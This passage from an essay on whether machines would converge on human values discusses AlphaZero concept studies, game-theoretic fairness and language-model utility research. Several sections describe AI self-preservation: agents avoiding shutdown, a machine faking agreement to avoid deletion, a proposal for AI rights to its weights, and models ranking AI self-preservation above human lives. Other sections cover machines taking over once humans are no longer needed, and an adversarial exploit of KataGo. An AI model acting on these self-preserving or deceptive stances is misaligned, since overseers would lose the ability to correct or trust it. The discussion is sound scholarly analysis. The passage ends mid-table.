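| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility matter much more |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to the usual ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, described a similar order before he saw these results. He compared games between copies of the program from different stages of training. The copy from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 of its games against the copy from 32,000 steps. Kramnik thought the main improvement after that was in king safety.

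A probe finds a correlation, so it might detect something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. It also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this second problem in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They took puzzles that people had sorted by strategic theme, found the pattern of activity in the network that went with each theme, and artificially strengthened it. The network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme when the researchers had identified the pattern accurately. At least some of these human concepts therefore seem to affect how AlphaZero plays.

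All the positions in the probing study came from human games, so it could not show whether the concepts would still match in positions people rarely reach. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong Go program that had also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against one strong version, mostly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late, although people can learn to see it fairly easily. Its concept of a safe group matched ours in ordinary play but failed in cases that a determined search could find, as the concepts of image classifiers do.

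Self-play also produced preferences that had no apparent basis in the game. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave the other reply a probability of 89% or more. The rules and training method were the same each time, so chance presumably decided which reply each network favoured. If some human values were also choices between equally good options, a machine could face all the pressures we faced and still choose differently.

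### The worth of the pieces

Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. AlphaZero started without these values. Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values from 10,000 fast games the program played against itself, by calculating how much each type of piece contributed to the chance of winning.

| Piece | Traditional value | Estimate from AlphaZero's games |
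|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.5 |

The two sets of figures agree closely, and where they differ, AlphaZero's often support what strong players already thought. For example, many strong players consider a bishop slightly better than a knight. But the figures are only averages, and AlphaZero does not use them when it plays. It will give up a queen for much less than 9.5 points if the resulting position is good enough.

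These values depend more on the game than on the program. Tomašev and colleagues also trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess with slightly different rules, and found that the pieces' values changed from one variant to another. In one variant, pawns could move sideways. In another, a player who forced stalemate, which leaves the opponent with no legal move but not in check, won the game instead of drawing it. One would expect a convergent abstraction to depend on the rules in this way.

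### Concepts that human games lack

These comparisons started from concepts people already had, so they could not reveal new ones. They also describe a program that is now about nine years old. In a later version of their study, published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to people.

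The researchers began with positions in which two copies of AlphaZero from late in its training, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a simple pattern of activity in the network that was stronger at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected ones. Each such pattern was a candidate concept, which could represent something AlphaZero was trying to achieve or avoid.

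Most of the candidate concepts were of little use, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. The copy studied some examples and was then tested on new ones. Only 2.4% of the candidates passed. Next, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the network's activity, first on positions from AlphaZero's games and then on positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

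The second filter is a reasonable but indirect test of novelty. It measures whether a pattern is typical of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player might have had an idea that left no clear trace there. Schut and colleagues accept that many of the concepts combine ideas chess players already know, but they think the combinations are new.

The four players who took part were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest in the world. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

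| Player (the study does not say which) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first have used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop to that same square. In one continuation, the pawn move allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6 on the traditional scale, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

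Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group of players who studied ordinary AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this less likely with such experienced players. Chance differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected the scores.

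Even so, the result suggests that people can learn concepts unlike their own. The players had not developed these concepts from centuries of human chess, yet they seem to have learned some of them from a handful of examples, perhaps without being able to put them into words. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

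The study cannot show that humans can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers selected only ones that were easy to teach to another network. Some of the rejected candidates were probably useless, but others may have been too difficult for that network to learn. The method also misses any concept that AlphaZero does not represent as a simple pattern.

Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons why AlphaZero's concepts differ from ours. People get tired and play with a clock running, so a player who is ahead often simplifies the position to finish the game safely. AlphaZero gets no extra reward for winning quickly, and may choose a slow plan that needs a lot of accurate calculation. People also expect their opponents to make mistakes, so in a level position they may choose a slightly worse move that is harder to answer. AlphaZero learned by playing against an equally strong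 opponent, so it picks moves that hold up against the best reply. Human rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, are partly adaptations to our limits. A machine without those limits can have the same goal as us and still have less use for some of our concepts.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and a machine's own ethics

Lu extends the comparison of Deep Blue with AlphaGo to ethics. Deep Blue is like a machine that merely conforms to moral rules people gave it. AlphaGo, which found strategies people could learn from, is like a machine that develops its own moral principles. Lu offers this as an analogy, not as proof that a machine could have an ethics.

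AlphaZero is a better example than AlphaGo because its standards came from its own games. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games, as Lu notes. AlphaZero also plays well in positions that nobody has seen before. Schut and colleagues have provided some direct evidence that experts can learn from it, which most discussions of machine insight lack.

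But AlphaZero is a difficult case for Lu's condition that a machine must be able to revise its own moral framework. Lu's military drone fails this condition because it only learns to earn more reward, and AlphaZero learns in much the same way. It revises its estimates of positions when they fail to predict results, but it never revises its aim of winning. If the drone's training cannot give it an ethics of its own, an ethical counterpart of AlphaZero seems unlikely to have one either.

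People gave both Deep Blue and AlphaZero the goal of winning, which the analogy also obscures. The programs differ in where they got their standards for judging positions. Suppose a hospital gives a machine the goal of saving as many lives as possible, and the machine finds an unfamiliar order for treating patients that works better than the doctors' own. The doctors could study the new order and adopt it, as Go professionals adopted AlphaGo's moves. They would learn something about how to save lives, but not whether saving the most lives matters more than, say, treating the sickest patient first. A machine with its own ethics would need a view on that question too.

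### A shared goal

Schut and colleagues make a similar distinction within chess. AlphaZero's final goal in every position is to get the best result. Its instrumental goals, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board, change with the position. Human players have much the same final goal during a game, so the concepts they share with AlphaZero are mostly about what helps a player win.

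King safety is a good example. Calling a king "exposed" both describes its position and criticises it, so the word works rather like a thick concept. AlphaZero seems to have learned something close to this concept. It usually avoids exposing its king, but in one puzzle it left its king in the centre of the board because other advantages mattered more. Like a good human player, it does not value a safe king for its own sake.

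AlphaZero shares human players' goal of winning, but it can play moves we find beautiful without valuing beauty. Schut and colleagues count queen sacrifices among the most beautiful ideas in chess, and AlphaZero plays some remarkable ones. But its training rewards only results. If a dull exchange of pawns gave it an expected result of 0.61 and a brilliant sacrifice 0.60, it would have no reason to choose the sacrifice. A human player might be tempted, because people often want to play beautifully as well as to win.

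A different goal would probably have led to different concepts. In antichess, players must capture whenever they can, the king is an ordinary piece, and the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A program that learned this game by self-play would have good reason to give its pieces away and no reason to protect its king. Its standards would seem perverse to someone who knew only ordinary chess, but good antichess players would probably recognise many of them.

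Chess is therefore fairly good evidence that a machine and people with the same goal and rules will come to agree on many of the means to that goal. It is no evidence that they would choose the same goal, because AlphaZero didn't choose its own. Chess also leaves out most of the situations where people need moral concepts. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so AlphaZero never had anything to gain by cooperating with its opponent or treating it fairly.

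## Whether fairness follows from strategic interaction

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in other settings agents can often gain by working together. If dealing with others gave almost any agent a reason to be fair, a machine with a purely mathematical goal might learn fairness without human examples. It would only have to work out what it needed from others and on what terms they would provide it. It would not need to discover the kind of moral truths that moral realists believe in.

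### Goals that serve almost any goal

Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The agent that computes digits of pi could compute more of them if it ran for longer, had a faster algorithm or acquired another power station. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could repeatedly check that it had made 32.

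We would easily understand goals like staying alive and owning better tools, because people have them too. But there is nothing particularly moral about these goals, since a burglar also has them.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), doubts that most of the list follows from rationality alone. He imagines an agent with random desires, so that every possible outcome gets a random score and none is more likely than another to score well. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing a power station and carrying on calculating.

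With three or more acts, those with predictable results come out best more often, because the expected score of an uncertain act is an average of many random numbers, which is seldom very high. The agent also tends to preserve its desires and to favour acts that give it more choices later. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose between two different outcomes, the best of the three will be behind the second door two times in three.

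Gallow finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because the agent could not predict what its more intelligent self would choose. This is a good reason to be cautious about predicting what an agent with unknown goals would do. But we know the digit-computing agent's goal, and more computers would help it compute digits, whatever a randomly chosen agent would do.

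Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it, let alone pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This is a fair reply to the claim that all intelligent agents must seek power, but it is less reassuring about an agent with a single mathematical goal, which has none of the values that restrain Thorstad.

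Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states, the agent does better by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves it no options, so they expected most agents to avoid it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are 97 such states and 3 outside, and the agent cares only about where it ends up, random rewards will put the best state in Dreamland 97 times in 100. If real agents would go there, Dreamland gives us an easy way to make them safe. If they would treat counting sheep as no better than being shut down, the number of states an option leads to is a poor predictor of what they want.

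Tarsney concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power is useful for most goals, but that we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. A gold mine and a university, for example, give their owners different kinds of power. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

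An agent with only these shared goals might still behave well for a long time. Bostrom's digit-computing agent would cooperate with people as long as it expected cooperation to produce more digits than destroying people would.

### Repeated games

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

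Tit for tat, a simple program by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, even though the entrants knew the results of the first. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points, while one who always defects gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. An agent that wants only points therefore has reason to cooperate if it expects to keep meeting the same partner.

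Tit for tat's success depended partly on the other entries. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving program, tit for two tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. Repeated play can also reward extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can ensure that it gains, for example, three times as much as the other, relative to mutual defection. The other player still does best by always cooperating, so repetition can make cooperation rational without making its results fair.

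### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, starts with a problem in which two people have to divide a cake and neither has any special claim to it. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Skyrms simulated large populations whose members play this game in random pairs. Demands become more common when they earn more than the average and rarer when they earn less. Skyrms (2007) points out that culture or social learning could produce this change, as could genetic inheritance, so the model might apply to machines. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that about 62% of randomly chosen starting populations end in equal division.

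The others get stuck in mixtures of modest and greedy players. The simplest version of the game, with only three possible demands, shows how.

| A player who demands | Gets from a player demanding 1/3 | Gets from a player demanding 1/2 | Gets from a player demanding 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose half the population demands 1/3 of a cake and half demands 2/3. The modest players always get 1/3. The greedy ones get 2/3 when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands half gets it only when meeting a modest player, and so averages 1/4. Fair behaviour therefore cannot spread, even though a third of the cake is wasted on average.

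Fair players can escape this trap if players meet their own type more often than by chance. Suppose one-fifth of each player's meetings are reserved for its own type and the rest are random. The mixture settles where greedy players still meet modest ones half the time. A fair newcomer also meets modest players half the time, and meets fair ones in another fifth of its meetings. It therefore gets half the cake in 7 meetings out of 10, an average of 0.35 of the cake per meeting. Everyone else averages 1/3, which is slightly less, so fair behaviour spreads.

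D'Arms, Batterman and Górny questioned this kind of sorting in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (1998), and argued that a more realistic model undermines Skyrms's account. We can't take sorting for granted, because although fair players gain by finding one another, greedy players would rather avoid each other and find modest partners.

Geography can also bring similar players together. In *Bargaining with neighbors* (1999), Alexander and Skyrms placed players on a grid, where they bargained with their neighbours and imitated successful ones. These populations almost always reached equal division, and quickly. *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* develops another spatial model in reply to D'Arms and colleagues. These models make the evolution of equal division more plausible for creatures that live near one another and copy what works, but software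 agents may have no neighbours in this sense.

All these models also assume that players have equal power and cannot tell one another apart. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young removed the second condition in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001) by giving their simulated agents visible but meaningless tags. Sometimes the agents settled into a convention in which those with one tag regularly demanded more from those with the other, who gave way. People and machines could easily tell one another apart, so equal division among machines might not extend to us.

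It is also unclear whether equal division in these populations counts as fairness. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* explains that researchers decide in advance which strategy is moral and then look for conditions under which it spreads. *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000) considers a conception of morality based on sanctions, which only some kinds of evolutionary explanation could account for. Skyrms's players demand half, but they do not blame or punish anyone for demanding more. They behave as fair people would in this one game but show no sign of having a concept of fairness. Skyrms says that different social contracts have evolved in different circumstances and that existing ones are not altogether admirable.

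### Bargaining over ten units

Real bargainers often differ in how well they would do without an agreement. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that takes this into account. Suppose two sides can share 10 units of something, and each values every unit equally. If they get a and b, and would have got d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, Nash's solution is the division that maximises

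(a − d₁) × (b − d₂), where a + b = 10

Nash derived his bargaining solution from four conditions. No other available agreement should be better for both sides, and the agreement should treat the two sides alike if their positions are the same. It should not depend on the scale used to measure either side's utility. Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen should not change the result.

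If neither side can get anything alone, the product is a × b, which is largest at 5 × 5 = 25. Now suppose the first side can get 6 units alone and the second still can't get any.

| First side gets | Second side gets | Gains from agreeing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 and 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 |

The solution is now 8 and 2. Cooperation adds 4 units to the 6 that the first side could have had anyway, and the two sides split those 4 equally.

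Whether people would call this fair probably depends on where the 6 units came from. If a farmer could grow 6 sacks of grain alone and 10 with a helper, many people would accept 8 for the farmer and 2 for the helper, though some would object if the helper was hungry. If the farmer could grow 6 sacks alone only because he had driven the helper off the land, hardly anyone would call that split fair. Nash's formula gives the same answer in both cases because it includes the 6 sacks but not the reason the farmer could grow them alone.

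The formula also gives more to the side that is less afraid of failure. Suppose neither side can get anything alone, but the second is poor and cares most about its first few units, so its utility is the square root of what it gets. The product a × √b is largest when the first side gets about 6.7 units and the second about 3.3. Most people would think that being poor is a reason to get more.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people. His rule compares how much each side gives up with the most it could have gained. In the case above, each side could have gained at most 4 units and settles for 2, so he also arrives at 8 and 2. But Gauthier added a condition, adapted from John Locke, that roughly says nobody may bargain from an advantage they got by making the other side worse off. If the farmer gained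 his 6 sacks by driving the helper away, the bargaining has to start again without that advantage.

This is much closer to what people mean by fairness. But it is hard to see why a self-interested agent would accept the condition if it could keep what it had taken. Gauthier thought people would have no reason to keep an agreement that began with coercion. That may be true of people who expect to become strong enough to resist, but the stronger side has little reason to worry about those who will stay weak.

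### Agents that learn by playing

Researchers have also studied agents that learn only from reward, with no human ideas about fairness built in. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues put two such agents in a simple video game where they collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire more often as apples became scarce. In a second game, the agents played wolves that earned more for catching prey if both were nearby, and they learned to hunt together.

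Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in the apple-gathering game and more cooperative in the hunting game. Greater learning ability made them better at whatever the game rewarded but had no consistent effect on how well they treated each other.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. Agents that took into account how their own behaviour would affect what the other learned came closer to reciprocity, playing much like tit for tat. The reward included nothing about fairness or kindness, although the researchers had designed the learning rule with other learners in mind.

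Cooperation of this kind can also harm people outside it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers whose prices were set by simple learning programs. The programs could communicate only through those prices, yet they learned to keep them above the competitive level, so customers paid more. They also learned to punish a seller that undercut the others by cutting their own prices for a time, so their behaviour in effect combined trust with retaliation.

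Learning agents have behaved more fairly when researchers made fairness part of the reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues reduced an agent's reward when that agent had much more or much less than others. Groups containing such agents did better at tasks like keeping a shared river clean, which selfish learners neglected. This is good evidence that caring about fairness can help a group, but the researchers built that concern into the agents, following an economic theory of how people behave.

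Experiments with populations of language models cannot show whether fairness would arise without human input, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about fairness, and usually about the games as well. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes gave agents based on older models resources that they could give away and that were worth twice as much to the recipient. Successful agents passed their strategies on to later generations. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became quite generous, while those based on GPT-4o did not. The rules were the same for both, so the difference presumably came from what each model had already learned in training.

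### Convergent evolution and the psychopathy pill

Sekatskaya thinks social life may lead different kinds of agent to the same moral rules. A group whose members killed one another freely would probably die out, so almost any social species will probably have a rule against it. Sekatskaya suggests that AI systems could adopt such rules for rational reasons if they lived among agents and benefited from cooperating with them. They might also learn the rules from human writing or in training, but then their values would not come from mathematics alone.

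Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group. People have obeyed versions of this rule for thousands of years while killing outsiders, so a lot depends on whom the machines would count as members. If kindness towards outsiders is as contingent as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, convergent evolution would not produce it.

Sekatskaya herself raises a harder problem, which is that a machine that controlled the computers it ran on could delete its conscience, while people cannot easily get rid of theirs. If its moral sense were all that kept it from taking over, why would the machine not delete that sense? She compares this to taking a "psychopathy pill", an imagined pill that would stop a person caring about babies.

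Sekatskaya's answer has two conditions. First, the machine must be a free agent that identifies with its moral sense, so that its moral values are among the stable preferences and higher-order goals that make it who it is. It would then judge the deletion by those values and reject it. Second, people must not have forced the values on it. A machine that learned to value autonomy while its owners threatened to delete it for disobedience would have good reason to fake agreement and wait. She therefore proposes a social contract that would give such machines legal rights to continue existing and to own their weights and the computing power they need.

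*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the idea that rationality alone would make an agent protect its goals. An agent makes a mistake if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but once it gives up that goal, neglecting those means is no longer a mistake. If this is right, a machine that took the pill would not necessarily have reasoned badly.

Sekatskaya can accept this, because in her account the machine refuses the pill out of concern for others. But her answer then applies only to a machine that already has such concern. A machine that behaved well because it needed partners would have no attachment to its moral sense, and would delete it if acting without moral limits became more useful than keeping its partners.

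### When one side no longer needs the other

Sekatskaya also argues that a secure peace would serve even machines without genuine moral concern better than a war. People maintain the power stations and supply chains that machines need, and an attack would put these at risk. There would also be many powerful machines, each with an interest in stopping any other from taking over.

The first part of this argument may well be right about peace even if it is wrong about fairness. Suppose again that people and machines have 10 units to share, and that the machines would certainly win a fight. The fight would destroy some units, the machines would keep the rest, and people would get nothing.

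| Units the fight would destroy | What the machines could secure alone | Nash's split (machines and people) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 and 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 and 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 and 0 |

As long as fighting destroys anything, both sides do better with an agreement. But as the machines learn to run the power stations themselves, they lose less in a fight, and the share they need to offer people shrinks. In the last row they gain nothing by keeping the peace. Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work, but she argues that starting a conflict would still put its own existence at risk. That risk gives the machines another reason to avoid fighting, but it would probably shrink too as they grew stronger.

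The machines' interest in restraining one another would protect people against a machine that threatened all the others. But if the machines could agree to take more from people, none of them would have a selfish reason to object. The pricing programs reached a similar arrangement even though they could not communicate with one another.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume thought that rules of justice are useful only when goods are neither extremely scarce nor unlimited, and when people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly generous. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us. Because Gauthier bases morality on mutual benefit, he reached a similar conclusion about beings who could contribute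 nothing to an agreement.

Both philosophers were thinking of people as the stronger side. If machines became much stronger than us, the philosophers' principles would leave us dependent on the machines' humanity, by which Hume meant sympathy for others. Strategic interaction gives an agent no reason to develop that sympathy towards those who can neither help nor harm it. Critics of Gauthier see this as a defect in his account of morality, since most people think harming a helpless person is especially unjust. If they are right, a machine that had learned only from bargaining would disagree with us about one of the clearest cases of injustice.

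### Keeping promises because it pays

Two agents can keep the same promises for years for different reasons, and the difference may appear only in the last round. Against tit for tat, a player who cooperates for all ten rounds gets 30 points, while one who cooperates for nine and then defects gets 27 + 5 = 32. An agent that cooperates only for points will therefore defect in the last round if it knows which round is last. If both players think this way, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same logic applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

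Gauthier thought a rational person would avoid this by becoming what he called a constrained maximiser, someone disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition even when they would gain more by cheating. Suppose an honest agent always finds honest partners and earns 3 points. A dishonest agent earns 5 if its partner fails to detect its disposition and 1 if the partner detects it and defects too. If the probability of detection is q, the dishonest agent's expected score is 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q. This is less than 3 only when q is above 1/2, so honesty is the better policy only if others recognise dishonesty more than half the time.

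This is a serious condition for machines, because a capable one might be very good at hiding its intentions. But if it made promise-keeping a final goal, as Bostrom suggests, and could prove it to others, they could trust it even in the last round. Machines that can read one another's programs might prove this more easily than people can, though people might not be able to check the proof.

Bostrom's remarks about parents show how something valued as a means can become an end. Someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake afterwards. Similarly, a machine might adopt promise-keeping because it was useful and from then on value it for its own sake. The machine would then share a value with humans, even though it started only from self-interest.

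This would still be a fairly narrow value. The machine would honour an 8 and 2 agreement as faithfully as a 5 and 5 one, and if it regarded threats as commitments, it would carry those out too. It would also have reason to limit its new goal to promises made to agents whose trust it needed. If it did, it would have no reason to keep a promise to a partner who had since died, as people sometimes do for friends.

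## What language models show about values learned by statistics

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss cruelty, fairness and beauty at length, whereas agents that learn by bargaining start with little more than a rule for counting points.

### How a language model gets its values

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model reads a large part of the internet and many books, and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. If it gives probability p to the word that comes next, its error is −log₂ p bits. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average error.

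Suppose a sentence reads "He pulled the wings off the fly, which was" and the next word is "cruel". A model that gave this word a probability of 0.1 has an error of 3.32 bits, and one that gave it 0.4 has an error of 1.32 bits. The model therefore reduces its error by learning what people call cruel. It reduces its error just as much by learning what a cruel character would say next, so pretraining teaches it the values of many speakers without committing it to any of them.

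In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers have another AI system make the comparisons, using principles that people wrote.

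The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs its code, and rewards correct results.

| Stage | What counts as success | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next word | The text itself |
| Feedback | Answers that raters prefer | The ratings or written principles |
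| Checkable tasks | A correct answer or a passed test | The choice of tasks and tests, and everything the model has already learned |

Human judgement enters at every stage, so a language model's values do not come from mathematics, logic and statistics alone. A model that condemns cruelty is therefore not evidence that mathematics alone would lead a machine to do so.

Learning to talk about a value is also easier than noticing when it is at stake. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three did well on three questions that mentioned dignity, but they nearly always failed in four scenarios where a human value was at risk and the question was about something else. Those chatbots are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it is still a good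 reason not to test for a concept by asking for its definition.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A better test is whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick the first one.

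They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the utility of an outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) rather than a single number. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means are 1.0 and 0.4 and each variance is 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.6, and the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

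The larger models had more consistent preferences. Random choices among three outcomes would produce circular preferences a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When answering open questions in their own words, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the activity inside the networks with a linear probe, the method that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. These predictions were more accurate for larger models.

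Some of the models' consistent preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

The exchange rates are less precise than they look, because a small difference in utility produces a large difference in the rate. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country as a · ln(N) + b, where a and b are constants. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is e^(d/a), where d is Japan's b minus America's b. If a were, for example, 0.2, a d of only 0.46 would give a rate of about ten to one, and a d of 0.92 would give about a hundred to one. A slight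 but consistent lean towards one answer can therefore look like extreme contempt for some people's lives.

Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because developers train them on much the same text, so the convergence may not show that intelligence leads to a common set of values.

### Whether the preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, altered the punctuation, renamed the options and surrounded the questions with unrelated computer code, and the rankings hardly changed.

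*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with the task. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

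One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing a single death in six of the seven world regions tested when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would say rather than expressing its own preferences, and Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate these possibilities. They argue that asking a model for its preferences without giving it a task is just another setting, so there is no special reason to think the answers reveal its real values.

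*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found a similar mixture when it compared language models with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. A model's answers could swing between opposing views after tiny changes in wording, but advanced models still had a stable core of values.

A consistent ranking may also have little effect outside the questions used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

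| What the prompt added | How often judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

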